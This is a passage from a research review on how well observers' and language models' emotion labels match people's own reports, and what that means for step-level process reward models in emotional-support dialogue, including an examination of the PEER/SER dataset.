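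Annotators who label a chat all read the same text, and shared guidelines encourage them to interpret it the same way. Some projects also have them discuss disagreements, but the shared text probably matters more than the discussion. Malloy and colleagues cite a study by Funder, Kolar and Blackman in which raters who knew someone from the same setting agreed at about .44 on that person's personality, against .25 for raters who knew the person from different settings. Whether the raters had met each other made little difference (.29 if they had, .26 if they had not). Keeping annotators apart therefore does little to make their judgements independent if they all see the same few lines.

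A calculation from Kenny (2021) shows how agreement and accuracy can come apart. He puts the agreement between two observers who know nothing about a person beyond appearance at .20, and attributes all of it to shared stereotypes. He estimates that these stereotypes correlate at .36 with people's actual personality. In his model, the average rating of $k$ such observers has a reliability of

$$\frac{0.2k}{1+0.2(k-1)}$$

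and its correlation with the truth is .36 times the square root of that reliability. Five observers would give a reliability of .56 and a correlation with the truth of .27. A hundred would give a reliability of .96 and a correlation of only .35. These figures concern personality traits, so the numbers for momentary feelings would differ. But whenever observers share only a stereotype, adding more of them can make their average almost perfectly repeatable without making it more accurate than the stereotype.

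Accuracy can also rise without agreement rising. Kenny explains that as observers get to know someone, their growing knowledge of the person raises agreement, but their declining reliance on a shared stereotype lowers it. The two effects largely cancel out. If the same happens with text, giving annotators more of a conversation could improve their labels and leave kappa unchanged. A developer who looked only at kappa might decide the extra text wasn't worth paying for.

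Agreement may deserve some weight. *Consensus Enables Accurate Social Judgments* (2021) argues that people should agree more often about valid cues than about invalid ones, since social perception would otherwise be too inaccurate to be adaptive. It says this claim still needs an empirical test. Even if the claim holds in general, developers need to know how often people agree but are wrong about the feelings they want to label.

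### When observers would rather not know

Systematic error can also come from sources other than stereotypes. Simpson, Ickes and Blackstone (1995) asked dating couples to rate and discuss pictures of people of the opposite sex whom they might later meet in a dating context. Some couples saw highly attractive people and others saw less attractive ones. The partners then watched a video of the discussion and inferred each other's thoughts and feelings. Accuracy was lowest among partners who were close, felt insecure about the relationship and had seen the highly attractive people. The three effects were additive, and perceived threat to the relationship accounted for them statistically.

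These partners knew each other far better than an annotator knows a stranger, yet they read each other worst when an accurate reading could have hurt. So errors in emotional inference can depend on what the observer stands to lose, and knowing the target better may not remove them. The result does not establish which mistaken readings the partners preferred. It is also a limited guide to annotation, because paid annotators have no relationship to protect. Feedback from people involved in a conversation is a greater concern. Someone who asks a model whether his girlfriend is losing interest may reward the step "she is probably just tired" because he hopes it is true.

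### A prediction for step-level rewards

If annotators rely mainly on what people usually feel, a PRM trained on their labels should favour typical readings and do worst on atypical targets. Average accuracy could hide this. Suppose 800 of 1,000 dental patients are nervous and the PRM always accepts "the patient feels nervous". It is right 80 per cent of the time but wrong about the other 200 patients.

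To test the prediction, researchers could collect messages with the senders' self-reports, then give a separate group only a description of each situation and ask how people would usually feel in it. They could then fit the truth-and-bias model, with the PRM's score as the judgement, and check whether $b$ is large and $t$ small, as predicted. They could also repeat Lewis and colleagues' shuffling, pairing each inferred feeling with the self-report of someone else in a similar situation. If the PRM seems almost as accurate with the wrong people's reports, it has learned mostly about the situation.

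Any model with too little information will do worse on atypical targets, even one trained on self-reports, so doing worse on them would not by itself show that observers' labels are at fault. A fair test would compare two PRMs trained on the same messages, one with observers' labels and the other with self-reports. If Omar's message contains a clue that he is calm and observers tend to miss it, the PRM trained on self-reports can learn to use it. If both PRMs fail equally on people like Omar, the messages contain too little information, and better labels would not help.

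### Typical readings as a default

One can reply that favouring the typical reading is usually sensible. Most people at the dentist's are nervous, and someone who must guess without further evidence should guess that Omar is too. Cronbach supports this with a calculation. Suppose that people's ratings have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and that an observer's predictions have the right average, a standard deviation of $s$ and a correlation of $r$ with the ratings. The mean squared error is

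$$\sigma^2+s^2-2rs\sigma$$

which is lowest at $s=r\sigma$. With $\sigma=2$ and $r=.40$, an observer whose predictions vary as much as people really do has an error of 4.8. One who predicts the average for everybody has an error of 4.0, even though the first has some real insight into individuals and the second has none. The best observer uses the same insight more cautiously, with a spread of 0.8, and has an error of 3.36. Cronbach also cites Gage's finding that people predicted a stranger's answers better by describing the typical member of the stranger's group than by trying to describe the individual.

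Knowledge of typical reactions is also easy to teach. In a study by Lorge and Diamond that Cronbach describes, judges estimated how many people would pass various test items. The worst judges' estimates correlated with the true figures at .56. After the researchers told them the difficulty of a few items, the correlation rose to .73, which was where the best judges had started. Telling annotators how often people in a given situation report each feeling might bring a similar improvement, although it would not help them recognise the exceptions.

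The reply justifies using the typical reading as a default, but a PRM should stay close to it only when a message gives little evidence, and move away from it when the message gives good evidence of something else. Cronbach similarly advised teachers to vary arithmetic assignments between pupils, because they can judge past achievement in arithmetic well, but to be much more reluctant to do so for creative potential in art, which is hard to judge. Finding out how far a PRM should move from the typical reading requires self-reports, since observers may miss the evidence.

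The most probable reading may also be the wrong one to act on, because some misreadings do more harm than others. Telling a calm patient not to worry does little harm, but a cheerful reply to a new mother who is grieving for her former self could hurt her. A reward based on the typical reading would favour the cheerful reply whenever her message looked like those of other new mothers.

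## Comparisons of people's own emotion labels with those of outside readers and models

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a poor match between an author's emotion labels and those of outsiders. A social media post read, "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove." When researchers asked which emotions the post expressed, its author chose love, excitement and optimism. Readers can tell that the author likes the bird, but they have little reason to add optimism.

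The laboratory studies mostly filmed people talking in sessions that psychologists had arranged. AI developers more often work with posts, chats and recordings that annotators have labelled, and they seldom ask the people who produced this material what they felt. A few research teams have asked, and their data can be used to check observers' labels on material much closer to what a developer would use for training.

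### Social media posts

Li and colleagues recruited 123 social media users in the United States, who uploaded screenshots of posts they had written between a day and a year earlier. The users labelled each post with every emotion they believed it expressed, choosing from a list of 27 emotions and "neutral". Six other people then labelled each of the 729 posts from the same list. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the writer on at least two of these. Five language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled the posts. Within each group, an emotion counted if a majority chose it.

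For single emotions, kappa between the outsiders and the authors ranged from 0 to 0.45. Outsiders did best with anger, love and sadness, and worst with realization, relief and approval. Li and colleagues also calculated *precision*, the share of the outsiders' labels that the author had chosen too, and *recall*, the share of the author's labels that the outsiders found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If a reader labelled the post about the dove with love and joy, precision would be 1/2, recall 1/3 and F1 0.4. The average scores over all categories were:

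| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with seven broad groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| People unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

For the last column, the team merged the 28 categories into seven, so a reader who chose approval when the author had chosen admiration was counted as correct. The scores rose but stayed low, so many of the outsiders' errors were not just confusions between near-synonyms.

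The models' higher F1 comes from recall. They identified more of the authors' emotions, but they also assigned more labels, and they labelled only 0.1 per cent of posts neutral, compared with 6.3 per cent for the authors. Precision is more relevant to step labels, because it measures how often the author agrees with an emotion that an outsider has attributed. The models were no more precise than similar people. Averaged across emotions, the authors had chosen only 38 per cent of the labels that each group assigned. The true error rate for steps may be lower, because an author picking from a list of 28 may skip an emotion that they would have confirmed if asked directly.

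On at least half of the posts in the comparison, the majority vote of the dissimilar readers included none of the emotions that the author had chosen. The voting rule is partly responsible, since no emotion gets a majority when three readers each choose different ones. When Li and colleagues scored readers individually, the average F1 was 0.30 for similar readers and 0.28 for dissimilar ones, a small but statistically significant difference. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race also made little practical difference.

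Agreement among the outsiders looked much higher. Averaged across emotions, the human annotators were unanimous on 70 per cent of posts and the models on 84 per cent. Much of this was agreement that an emotion was absent, which is easy when most posts express only a few of the 28. For example, the human annotators were unanimous about relief on 78 per cent of posts, although it was one of the emotions on which they matched the authors' own labels worst.

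The authors labelled what their posts expressed, which may not be what they felt. Someone who wrote a cheerful post on a miserable day could honestly choose joy. Outsiders did poorly even though one would expect this question to favour them, since it is about the text in front of them. Because the labels describe expression, the study doesn't directly test a step such as "the author feels excited". Outsiders could make more errors about feelings, because they could correctly read what a post expresses and still be wrong if the author did not mean it.

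The labels that writers gave their own posts have weaknesses too. Two of the researchers flagged 9.2 per cent of these labels as ones that the content of the post could not reasonably justify. The researchers kept them in the analysis because an odd label may still be true. That was the right decision, since removing them would have meant using an observer's judgement to correct the writers in a study designed to test observers. But nobody asked the writers to label the same posts twice. If they would often have chosen differently the second time, even a perfect reader could not have matched their labels closely. Psychologists correct correlations for attenuation for the same reason.

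### Customer-service chats

The closest evidence for a model that talks to customers comes from a Belgian study, *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025). It used the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person poses as a machine. The 179 participants, mostly women in their early twenties, each played a customer in 12 typed chats with what they believed were automated agents for airlines, online shops, travel agencies and telephone companies. Student workers wrote the agents' replies and steered each chat towards a good, neutral or bad ending, sometimes by being unhelpful.

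After the last chat, the participants labelled their own messages from the first one, choosing from ten emotions, "neutral" and "emotion label not found". Three trained annotators labelled the same 838 messages. Labat and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa. Alpha was 0.61 among the annotators but averaged 0.21 between an annotator and the participants.

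The next table shows how much the annotators agreed with one another and how much their labels overlapped with the participants'. For a given label, overlap is the number of messages to which both the participant and an annotator gave that label, divided by the number to which at least one of them did.

| Label | Agreement among annotators (kappa) | Overlap with participants |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.96 | 28% |
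| Neutral | 0.65 | 41% |
| Anger | 0.55 | 23% |
| Joy | 0.46 | 13% |
| Annoyance | 0.32 | 15% |

The gratitude labels come close to being reliable but not valid. Annotators almost never disagreed about them, probably because customers write "thank you" and annotators look for those words. Yet in 56 per cent of the messages that either the participant or the annotator labelled with gratitude, only the annotator used the label. By these figures, participants confirmed only about a third of the annotators' gratitude labels. A PRM trained on such labels would learn to equate saying thanks with feeling grateful.

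The participants also reported feelings that the annotators missed. In more than 70 per cent of the cases labelled fear, relief or admiration, only the participant had given that label. Annotators often labelled relief as gratitude. People who write "thank you" after somebody has solved their problem may well be relieved, but an annotator who has to choose a word will tend to pick "gratitude" because it fits the phrase.

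In studies like Labat and colleagues', annotators choose emotion labels themselves, whereas in step labelling they judge one that a model proposes. They might readily accept "relieved" even if they would never have thought of it. The study's figures could therefore overstate how often annotators would reject a true step, and they don't show how often annotators would accept a false one that sounds plausible.

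Misreading doesn't account for all of the gap. Two of the annotators had earlier played the agents and the third was one of the researchers, so they shared training and definitions that the participants lacked. This probably explains the disagreement over "desire". In 91 per cent of the cases where that label was used, only the annotators had used it. A customer who wants a refund may not think of wanting as an emotion, and psychologists usually don't class it as one. The participants were also role-playing, so someone who typed an angry message about an imaginary parcel may not have been angry, and could have labelled either the customer's feelings or their own.

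### When speakers rate themselves

The two previous studies asked people to choose emotion words. In research on speech, people more often rate *valence* (how negative or positive they feel) and *activation* (how calm or excited they feel). *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) used the concordance correlation (CCC) to compare speakers' ratings with observers' in two collections of recordings, MuSE and IEMOCAP.

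| | MuSE | IEMOCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of speech | monologues, not acted | acted conversations |
| When speakers rated themselves | just after each monologue | later, after watching the recording |
| Average stretch covered by one self-rating | 121 seconds | 4.3 seconds |
| CCC with observers, activation | −0.04 | 0.56 |
| CCC with observers, valence | 0.30 | 0.78 |

Observers' ratings of valence would seem either fairly accurate or poor, and their ratings of activation either useful or worthless, depending on which of the two collections of recordings a developer looked at. The collections differ in at least three ways, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes to the gap in results, though some of the explanations can be narrowed down.

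Timing is the explanation that El-Tawil and colleagues consider likely. Speakers in IEMOCAP watched themselves before giving their ratings, so they had the same evidence as an observer and may have partly reconstructed their feelings from it. Hall and Schmid Mast could not exclude this bias in their own experiment. But watching might also bring back a real memory that a hasty rating would have missed. A better experiment would have the same speakers rate themselves twice, once immediately and once after watching. If the later ratings were closer to the observers', researchers would still have to decide whether the immediate or the later ratings recorded the feeling better.

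Rereading one's own words is not enough to produce close agreement with outsiders. The customers in the Belgian study had the text in front of them when they labelled their messages, after eleven further chats. The people who wrote the social media posts also had their text in front of them, up to a year later. Both groups' labels still differed widely from those of outsiders. The comparison with IEMOCAP is loose, because both groups were choosing among emotion words and had no film of their faces to watch.

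Acting probably raises agreement as well. An actor who plays an angry character tries to make the anger visible, and afterwards may rate how angry the performance was, which is also what the observers rate. In an ordinary monologue, people have no such reason to display what they feel, and some will try to hide it. High agreement between actors' self-reports and observers' ratings may therefore not carry over to real users.

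Segment length seems to matter less. In MuSE, speakers gave one rating for a monologue of about two minutes, while observers rated segments averaging 12.5 seconds. A speaker who began cheerful and ended gloomy would have a rating somewhere in between, which would fit few of the segments. If this mismatch were the main cause of disagreement, averaging the observers' ratings over the whole monologue should remove most of it. When El-Tawil and colleagues did this, the CCC for valence rose only from 0.30 to 0.35, and the CCC for activation fell further below zero.

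This check is inconclusive. Averaging narrows the spread of the observers' ratings, and the CCC penalises any mismatch in spread. Speakers may also judge two minutes by the strongest or last moment rather than the average. And length is hard to separate from timing, because nobody can stop a speaker every four seconds to ask how she feels. Step labels have the same problem. "How did you feel during this chat?" can be asked as soon as the chat ends, but it is too broad for a step about one message. Asking about each message either interrupts the conversation or relies on memory.

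### Models trained on observers' labels

El-Tawil and colleagues also trained one audio model and two text models on observers' ratings, using the training portion of a collection of about 150,000 podcast segments. They then compared the models' predictions on MuSE and IEMOCAP with both the speakers' own ratings and observers' ratings. These models predict ratings and are not PRMs, but a PRM trained on annotators' labels would need a similar test.

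On MuSE, the audio model's predictions of activation had a CCC of 0.48 with the observers' ratings and 0.03 with the speakers' own. For valence, the better text model scored 0.64 with the observers and 0.31 with the speakers. A developer who had only the observers' ratings would have concluded that both models worked on new people and new material. The gaps were much smaller on IEMOCAP, where the audio model scored 0.61 with the observers and 0.53 with the speakers for activation, and 0.45 and 0.42 for valence. One would expect this, since speakers and observers agree more closely on that dataset.

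The team then trained the podcast models further on the self-reports from IEMOCAP and tested them on MuSE again. Valence predictions improved slightly for one text model, from 0.32 to 0.34, but worsened for the other, from 0.31 to 0.27, and for the audio model, from 0.26 to 0.04. El-Tawil and colleagues attribute the declines to IEMOCAP's acted speech. A developer who replaces annotators' labels with self-reports therefore needs reports from people in situations like those where the model will be used.

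Agreement with speakers' own ratings was much better for personally significant content. An open-weight language model, gpt-oss-20B, scored every sample from 1 to 5 for how personally significant its content was to the speaker. For the most significant monologues in MuSE, the valence it inferred had a CCC of 0.8 with the speakers' ratings. At the next level down it was 0.49, and at the two lowest levels the models' CCCs were near zero. In IEMOCAP, the corresponding figures were 0.7, 0.65 and about 0.25. El-Tawil and colleagues suggest that people show more of their inner state when the subject matters to them. If so, observers' labels might be fairly safe when someone describes an event like a divorce, but nearly useless when the subject matters little to the speaker.

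There is a statistical reason to be careful here. Suppose that a model's predictions equal the speaker's rating plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and that the ratings themselves have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The CCC is then

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2+1}$$

which is 0.33 for $\sigma = 0.5$ and 0.89 for $\sigma = 2$. People who talk about important things probably feel either very good or very bad, while those who talk about trivial things all feel more or less neutral. The CCC would then be higher for important subjects even if the model's errors were equally large. El-Tawil and colleagues did check that significance and valence were almost uncorrelated, but this does not exclude the possibility, because very good and very bad experiences would cancel out in the correlation. The scores for significance also came from a language model, and the researchers looked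 through only a tenth of them for obvious errors. So the finding is promising, but nobody should yet use such a score to decide which annotators' labels to trust.

### Whose view language models reproduce

The speech models were trained on observers' ratings, so it isn't surprising that they predicted observers' ratings better. General language models learn from many kinds of text, including many first-person accounts of feelings, and could in principle have learned either point of view.

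Tak and Gratch (2024), in *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective*, were the first to compare the two directly. They began with 200 short stories that psychologists had written, each to convey one of 20 emotions without describing the character's reaction. In one, a student fails a quiz because her section leader forgot to assign the reading. GPT-4 rated the stories on ten appraisals, such as how pleasant the event was and who had caused it. A statistical classifier identified the intended emotion 94.5 per cent of the time from GPT-4's ratings and 45.8 per cent of the time from human readers' ratings. This was partly because GPT-4 gave nearly the same ratings each time, while people differed from one another. The correct answers also came from the psychologists who wrote the stories, so this first test measured agreement about fictional characters.

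The second test used 1,200 accounts of real events by people who had labelled their own emotions and rated the event on 21 appraisals. Five readers had done the same for each account. On 20 of the 21 appraisals, GPT-4 agreed more closely with the average reader than with the author. Some of the figures, again as Krippendorff's alpha, were:

| Appraisal | GPT-4 and average reader | GPT-4 and author | Average reader and author | Readers with one another |
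|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Suddenness | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Effort required | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Could accept the consequences | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

GPT-4 and the average reader were about equally close to the author on these four appraisals, and usually closer to each other. GPT-4's emotion labels also matched the readers' majority choice better than they matched the authors' own labels. Authors, readers and GPT-4 hardly agreed with one another on whether the author could accept the consequences. Outsiders can often tell from a written account whether an event was pleasant, but seldom how well its author could accept what followed.

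GPT-4 is several generations old, but later studies have extended these findings without contradicting them. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, on about 33,700 Reddit posts in which people had named their own feelings in phrases such as "I feel" followed by an emotion word. The researchers hid that word and asked the models to supply it. The models seldom found the exact word, though some often came close to the basic emotion behind it. In one post, the hidden word was "afraid". The writer had got a part in a film, which would thrill most people, but the director did not know that the writer had no acting experience.

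Exact matching is a harsh test because the hidden words cover 251 emotions, many of them nearly interchangeable. The hidden word is also part of a public statement, and someone may write "I feel fine" on Reddit when they don't. But the writer chose that word, and Shu and colleagues found that the models' words sometimes fitted the context less well than the writers' did.

Other recent work suggests that models only roughly resemble "the average observer". In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025), GPT-4o's ratings of emotional material correlated with people's at 0.9 or higher in many cases, but varied much less than people's. *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026) compared the judgements of three models and three people on whether passages expressed a given emotion. The models were unanimous on 85.2 per cent of the passages, but their majority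 agreed with the human majority on only 58.1 per cent. Half of the passages had passed an earlier filter by language models and half had failed it. If the three models also accepted about half, chance alone would have produced about 50 per cent agreement.

These two findings are compatible. A strong correlation over a wide range of material shows that models rate a funeral as sadder than a picnic, but not that they draw the line between "expresses sadness" and "does not" where people do, and a binary step label depends on that line. When all three models agreed, their match with the human majority rose to 65.8 per cent, so unanimity among models is some evidence of how people would label a text, but much weaker evidence than it appears.

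The wording of a question can also change a model's reading. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compared models' appraisals of situations described in the first person and then in the third. The overall arrangement of emotions stayed much the same, and only a few models were very sensitive to the change. Where answers shifted, models tended to rate the same distressing situation as less unpleasant, less effortful and less unfair when it happened to somebody else. Steps in a model's reasoning are normally in the third person ("she feels cheated"), so a model with this tendency might understate how bad things are for the target. Developers could test for this by describing the same event to the model in both the first and third person.

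### How a model can beat people and still be wrong

Li and colleagues found that models' labels were closer to the authors' own than human annotators' labels were, at least by F1. In *Reading between the lines*, Oded, Rubin and colleagues (2026) at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem gave GPT-4, Claude and Gemini transcripts of videos in which people told emotional stories from their own lives. The models and 127 students had to infer the speakers' emotional states. Some students read the transcripts, while others watched the videos, so they could also see faces and gestures and hear voices. The models were at least as accurate as the students, both overall and for positive and negative emotions separately.

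So words can contain more information about feelings than people usually extract from them. In Hall and Schmid Mast's experiments, students who had only a transcript did worse than those who also heard the voice, but their performance doesn't show the limit of what can be inferred from text. But a person telling an emotional story tends to put the emotion into words, which makes the task easier than reading "thanks, I'll try that". Such stories also resemble the personally significant speech on which the speech models did best.

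The preprint of *Reading Between the Lines* concluded that words alone can support "high empathic accuracy". In the journal version, the researchers dropped "high" and wrote of "accuracy in emotional appraisal". The omission of "high" matters because the models' doing as well as a group of students doesn't show how close either came to the speakers' own labels.

A model can match writers' own emotion labels better than almost any outside reader and still be far off, because readers make two kinds of error. Some errors are particular to one reader, who may be distracted, gloomy by nature or inclined to choose the middle of the scale. Others are shared, because readers draw the same wrong conclusion from the same words. A model that gives the average reading avoids the individual errors but still makes the shared ones.

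Suppose that Elena talks about her father's funeral and rates her sadness at the time as 4 out of 10, because after his long illness she felt mostly relief. Observers rate her sadness at 7 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. An observer's mean squared error is the square of the shared error plus the variance between observers:

$$(7-4)^2 + 2^2 = 13$$

A model that answers 7 is three points too high, which gives it a squared error of 9, still well below the typical observer's. About half the observers, those who happened to say less than 7, will be closer to Elena's own rating than the model is. It will be a different half for the next speaker, so over enough speakers hardly any individual observer will be as accurate as the model, although it has detected nothing that the observers as a group missed.

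Tak and Gratch's figures fit this account well. For suddenness, GPT-4 agreed with the average reader (0.77) far more than readers agreed with one another (0.49), and it predicted the author as well as the average reader did (0.55). If one treats these alphas as correlations, which is only roughly correct, the best combination of GPT-4 and the average reader would correlate with the author at 0.58, slightly better than the average reader alone.

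Averaging is unlikely to explain everything that Li and colleagues found, because their human labels also came from a majority vote and the models did better mainly by identifying more emotions. The annotators may also have done worse because they earned only two dollars for labelling five to ten posts and had no incentive to match the author's own labels. A more direct test would be to check whether a model's ratings still predict the target's report after controlling for the average rating of many observers. If they do, the model has picked up something about individuals that the observers missed.

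If models only average out the noise in human readings, a developer who replaces annotators with models will get cheaper, more consistent step labels that still contain the errors annotators share.

### Uses for which the average observer is the right standard

So far, any difference from the target's own report has counted as an error. Tak and Gratch argue that whether it should depends on how the model is used. A model that helps people write stories should follow the general view of how events make people feel, since readers will bring that view to the story. A model for personal therapy has to stay close to what the individual actually feels.

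The argument extends to any task about how a text comes across. Someone who asks whether an email to a colleague sounds angry wants to know how the colleague will take it, even if the sender was calm. Li and colleagues criticize outsiders' labels for private states but accept them for detecting toxic or hateful language, where readers' reactions are part of what the labels are meant to measure. In these cases, agreement among annotators is the fact in question rather than a substitute for a missing one, and a large enough panel can establish it.

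Tak and Gratch add practical reasons for using outsiders' labels. These are easier to standardise than self-reports, which suffer from faulty memory and depend on personal circumstances that no reader knows. They may also raise fewer privacy concerns, because nobody has to disclose how they really felt. A model with no information about the individual can also hardly do better than a general reading. But Tak and Gratch warn that relying on the average observer could over-generalise, reduce diversity and repeat social prejudices about who feels what.

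The last two reasons are weaker than the argument about stories. Developers may use something else because self-reports are private or hard to collect, but that does not make the substitute correct. The lack of information about an individual justifies a cautious statement about most people, but not the claim that this person is grateful.

Even where the average observer is the right standard, a developer has to specify which observers. People who shared an author's age, gender and race read the posts slightly differently from people who did not, and the colleague who receives the email may not resemble either group. The wording of the step should also match the standard, for example "most readers would take this message as grateful".

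Customer service can require both standards. A polite reply to "thank you" is appropriate whether or not the customer feels grateful, so the average reading is good enough for choosing the next message. But if the company counts grateful messages to find out whether its customers are content, it needs to know what they felt. In the Belgian chats, about two thirds of the messages in that count would have come from customers who reported no gratitude.

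## A training experiment with human labels on each empathy step

None of the models in those comparisons learned from labels on reasoning steps. *PEER* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that did, built for emotional support conversations, in which a *seeker* types about a problem and a *supporter*, human or machine, replies. People marked each step of a supporter's reasoning as correct or incorrect, including a step that states what the seeker feels. The team trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a supporter model by reinforcement learning. They first posted the paper in August 2025 and have since revised it.

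### Three steps and a label for each

The supporter model writes three steps before each reply:

| Step | What the model has to state |
|---|---|
| History | what the seeker's problem is, and whether the conversation has reached the stage of exploring it, reassuring the seeker or suggesting action |
| Emotional state | whether the seeker's feeling is positive, negative or neutral, how intense it is, and which of 11 categories fit it, such as joy, anxiety or shame |
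| Strategy | which of eight kinds of support to offer, such as a question, comfort or a suggestion |

To build their dataset, SER, the researchers cut existing conversations off at chosen points and had GPT-4o write the three steps and a reply. Twenty trained annotators, recruited through a crowdsourcing platform, had to mark each step "True" if it was correct and "False" if they believed anything in it was wrong. They also compared GPT-4o's reply with the original one and said which was better, or whether both or neither were acceptable. Two annotators labelled each item independently, and a third settled any disagreement. This produced 21,868 labels on 5,467 dialogues, with three step labels and one preference label per dialogue. The researchers kept 563 dialogues for testing.

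The annotators had the conversation and, in 36 per cent of cases, a picture of a face. They had no statement from the seeker about what the seeker felt.

### Who the seekers are

Many of the dialogues have no real speaker who could be asked what they felt. SER draws on at least eight public collections, and language models wrote much of the material. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT invent both the situations and the dialogues in *ESCoT*. *Building Emotional Support Chatbots in the Era of LLMs* (2023) describes a collection that people and language models produced together. For *SMILE* (2023), ChatGPT rewrote a single question and answer as a conversation of at least ten exchanges. SoulChat used the same method, according to *Psy-Insight* (2025), and *PsyDT* (2024) built longer conversations from SoulChat's texts, using 12 real counselling sessions as examples. A real person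 may have posted the original question, but ChatGPT wrote the later messages, so they don't record what anyone felt.

An author can decide what an invented character feels, but SER's annotators did not write these dialogues. Each label is one reader's judgement of a character generated by a language model, and that character may have no definite feeling for the label to match. The dialogues also may not represent real seekers well. Experts who compared ChatGPT's counselling sessions with human ones for *Psy-Insight* found ChatGPT's empathy shallow and its emotional interaction thin.

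The paper lists two sources of faces. Chu, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multimodal Emotional Support Conversation Systems*, took clips from the television drama *In Treatment*, so the clients are characters played by actors. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multimodal Empathetic Response Generation*, started from written dialogues, some of them generated by GPT-4, and filmed volunteers reading them aloud with the emotion that suited the text. They kept a recording only if three checkers approved its content and emotion. A sad face in these recordings means that a volunteer performed sadness recognisably, so an annotator who uses it to check the step "the seeker feels sad" is checking that step against the script again.

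ESConv is the only one of the eight collections in which real seekers typed all the seeker messages. To build it for *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) recruited crowdworkers to talk about their own problems, about three quarters of which were current. Before each chat, the seeker chose one of seven emotions and rated its intensity from 1 to 5. The seeker rated the intensity again afterwards, and the average fell from 4.04 to 2.14.

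These ratings are self-reports from the targets. *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (2025) used them to build a model that estimates how strong a seeker's negative feelings are after a conversation. SER's labelling procedure does not use them. They would cover only some of its steps, since they describe the beginning and end of a chat, while Wang and colleagues sampled mostly from the middle. Their sampling formula makes the middle round of a conversation about seven times as likely to be chosen as the last.

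Liu and colleagues also revised the seekers' ratings in about 11 per cent of the conversations in ESConv. In 130 conversations that otherwise met the standard for inclusion, the seeker's ratings showed no improvement. Liu and colleagues concluded that most of these seekers had misread the scale, taking a high number to mean a good mood, and revised the ratings in 92 per cent of the 130. They were probably right about many, since they had other evidence such as the seekers' comments, but each revision replaced a self-report with an observer's judgement.

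### Whether the steps are "relatively objective"

Wang and colleagues asked annotators to label each step True or False because they consider the correctness of reasoning "relatively objective", and to compare replies because they consider reply quality more subjective. The agreement between annotators seems to support this, with a kappa of 0.69 for the step labels and 0.56 for the preferences. Overall, about a quarter of the steps were marked False. If each annotator marked that share False, a kappa of 0.69 means two annotators gave the same label about 88 per cent of the time.

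That figure covers all three steps together, and the paper gives no separate kappa for the emotional state. The history step may have raised the combined figure, because annotators can check it largely against the transcript. In Chu and colleagues' television clips, trained annotators had a kappa of 0.57 when they named the characters' emotions and 0.69 when they named the therapist's strategy, so agreement on feelings may be lower in SER too. But Chu and colleagues' annotators had to choose one of seven emotions, whereas SER's only had to accept or reject a reading that GPT-4o had already written. It is easier for annotators to agree that "sad and somewhat anxious" is acceptable than to choose the same emotion independently.

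The comparison with preferences is also uneven, because annotators had two options for each step and four for each pair of replies. Even a high kappa for the emotional state would show only that the labels were reliable.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite order for a different kind of process label, with annotators agreeing less about process than about outcome. At least two people judged each of 106 recorded attempts by an AI agent to carry out tasks on websites. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.57 on whether the agent had achieved the user's goal. On whether it had worked well along the way, kappa was 0.45 for a yes-or-no verdict and 0.36 for detailed scores that the researchers converted to pass or fail. The researchers call the evaluation of process "inherently more subjective".

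The two studies probably differ because they count different things as outcomes. Whether an agent booked the right table is close to a matter of fact, while SER's annotators chose which of two replies they preferred. The kappas probably don't show that a stranger's feelings are more objective than recorded clicks.

Rosset and colleagues also had annotators judge outcomes alone, then read an automatic verifier's reasons. The annotators changed 16.6 per cent of their outcome verdicts, nearly all from success to failure. One had given an agent credit for a list of services at UPS shops because they sounded like normal UPS services, then went back to the screenshots and found that none of them showed these services. The annotator became more cautious about "rewarding plausibility over verified completion". Annotators who accept an inferred feeling because it is plausible have no similar record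 to check it against.

### A sad reading of a cheerful message

Wang and colleagues give an example of what a label on the emotional state can establish. A seeker spending the holidays alone says they feel lonely and can't concentrate on a film. The supporter suggests online strategy games, and the seeker likes the idea, thanks the supporter warmly and leaves to look for one. In GPT-4o's step, the seeker is described as mainly showing negative emotions of moderate intensity, including loneliness, sadness and frustration. The step is labelled False, with the explanation that the seeker's emotions have become positive, "showing happiness".

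The label does identify a real fault. GPT-4o's instructions asked for the emotional state in the seeker's last sentence, which is cheerful, but the step describes the start of the conversation. Anyone can check this by reading the final message, and a reward model that learned to detect such lapses would be useful.

But the label can't show that the seeker was happy. Someone can be pleased with a suggestion and still dread the evening, or use exclamation marks because the supporter has been kind. Customers in the Belgian chats, similarly, often wrote "thank you" without reporting gratitude. If the holiday conversation came from ESConv, the seeker's rating after the chat would be better evidence, though a fall from 5 to 3 would mean that the seeker felt better but was still sad.

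The instructions make the label harder to interpret. GPT-4o had to describe the last sentence, but annotators had to judge the seeker's state from the face and the earlier dialogue, and their guidelines did not mention the last sentence. An annotator who considered the whole conversation could reasonably have accepted loneliness. The step also contains several claims, about the direction of the feeling, its intensity, the emotions involved and their cause. A single False label covers all of them, so the reward model gets no information about whether "lonely" was wrong or only "moderate".

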